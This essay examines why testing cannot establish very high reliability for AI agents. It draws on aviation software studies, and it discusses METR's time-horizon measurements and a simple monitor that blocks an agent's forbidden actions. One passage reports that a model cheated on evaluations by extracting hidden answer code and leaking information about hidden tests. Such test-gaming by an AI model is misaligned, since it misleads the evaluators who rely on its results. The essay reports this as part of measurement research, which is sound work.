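Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. The usual target for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such a rate. By the calculation above, doing so would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

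They also rejected running several separately written programs and taking a vote, because experiments had found that programs by different teams tend to fail on the same inputs. To measure how often the programs fail together, engineers would need as much testing as for a single program with the same target.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a rational observer should believe after a series of successes. If the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees n correct outputs in a row,

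P(next m outputs are all correct) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 299 correct outputs, the chance that the next 300 will all be correct is 300/600, or 50%. A clean record therefore justifies some confidence about a future run of about the same length, but not a much longer one. After 1,000 correct outputs, the chance of a million more without an error is 0.1%.

One reply is that engineers rarely start from ignorance. Suppose a proof and a careful review make an observer 90% sure that a program has no faults. After 299 successes, the chance that the next output is wrong is at most about 1 in 7,600, whatever failure rate the program would have if it were faulty. Without that prior evidence, the estimate would be 1 in 301. But most of this improvement comes from the 90% figure, which the tests did not establish. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence and concluded that, for extremely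 low target failure rates, the observer would have to be almost convinced that the program met the target before testing began.

Another reply is to back up a complex component with one so simple that it may have no faults, an arrangement that Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action on one task in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor blocking such actions has any fault. The probability that a forbidden action gets through on a given task is then at most 1 in 100,000, provided that the two figures are known or the doubts about them are unrelated. The 1% again expresses confidence in a proof or a review, but such confidence is far easier to justify for a short monitor than for a neural network.

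Dividing a task into steps does not by itself save labour. To show that a run of 100 steps fails less than 1% of the time, without assuming independent errors, a developer can show that each step fails less than 0.01% of the time. This requires checking about 30,000 steps and finding no failures, which is as much work as checking 300 complete runs. The developer saves labour only if steps take less work to label than finished products, or if the same steps occur in many tasks. The puzzle moves in MAKER met both conditions, because a program could generate any number of them with known answers.

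### The shortage of long tasks

Most agent work doesn't need the reliability of an airliner, and it is feasible to collect a few hundred checked examples of a ten-minute task. But for tasks that take a person days, even the most closely watched measurements include very few examples.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set it uses to measure time horizons from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

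If an agent solved all five of the longest tasks, this would show with 95% confidence only that its success rate on such tasks is above 55%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each agent makes six attempts per task. Thirty successes on the five tasks would raise the figure to about 90% if the attempts were independent, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

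METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this collection of tasks. It estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Companies usually need a far higher success rate than 50%, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

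In June, uncertainty about the labels outweighed uncertainty from small samples. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's estimated 50% horizon depended on how METR scored such runs.

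| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding runs with cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The intervals also assume that METR detected the cheating correctly. Software and language models flag suspicious runs, METR staff search for more by hand, and several people review the flagged ones, so every new model adds to the labelling work.

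METR published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new tasks partly relieve the shortage of checked examples, but the open-ended ones need human judges, who are slower than automatic scoring.

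Success on such a collection may also not carry over to a company's own work. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that software can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's measurements suggest. The comparison is not controlled, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent, but it illustrates why a company needs labelled examples from its own tasks.

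Those examples may also go out of date before the company has enough of them. If an expert needs one working day to judge a week-long piece of work, one person would need more than a year to check 299 accepted outputs. Between February and May 2026, METR added at least seven newly measured models to its tracker. A company that switched to a new model during its review would have to show that the old examples still applied or start again.
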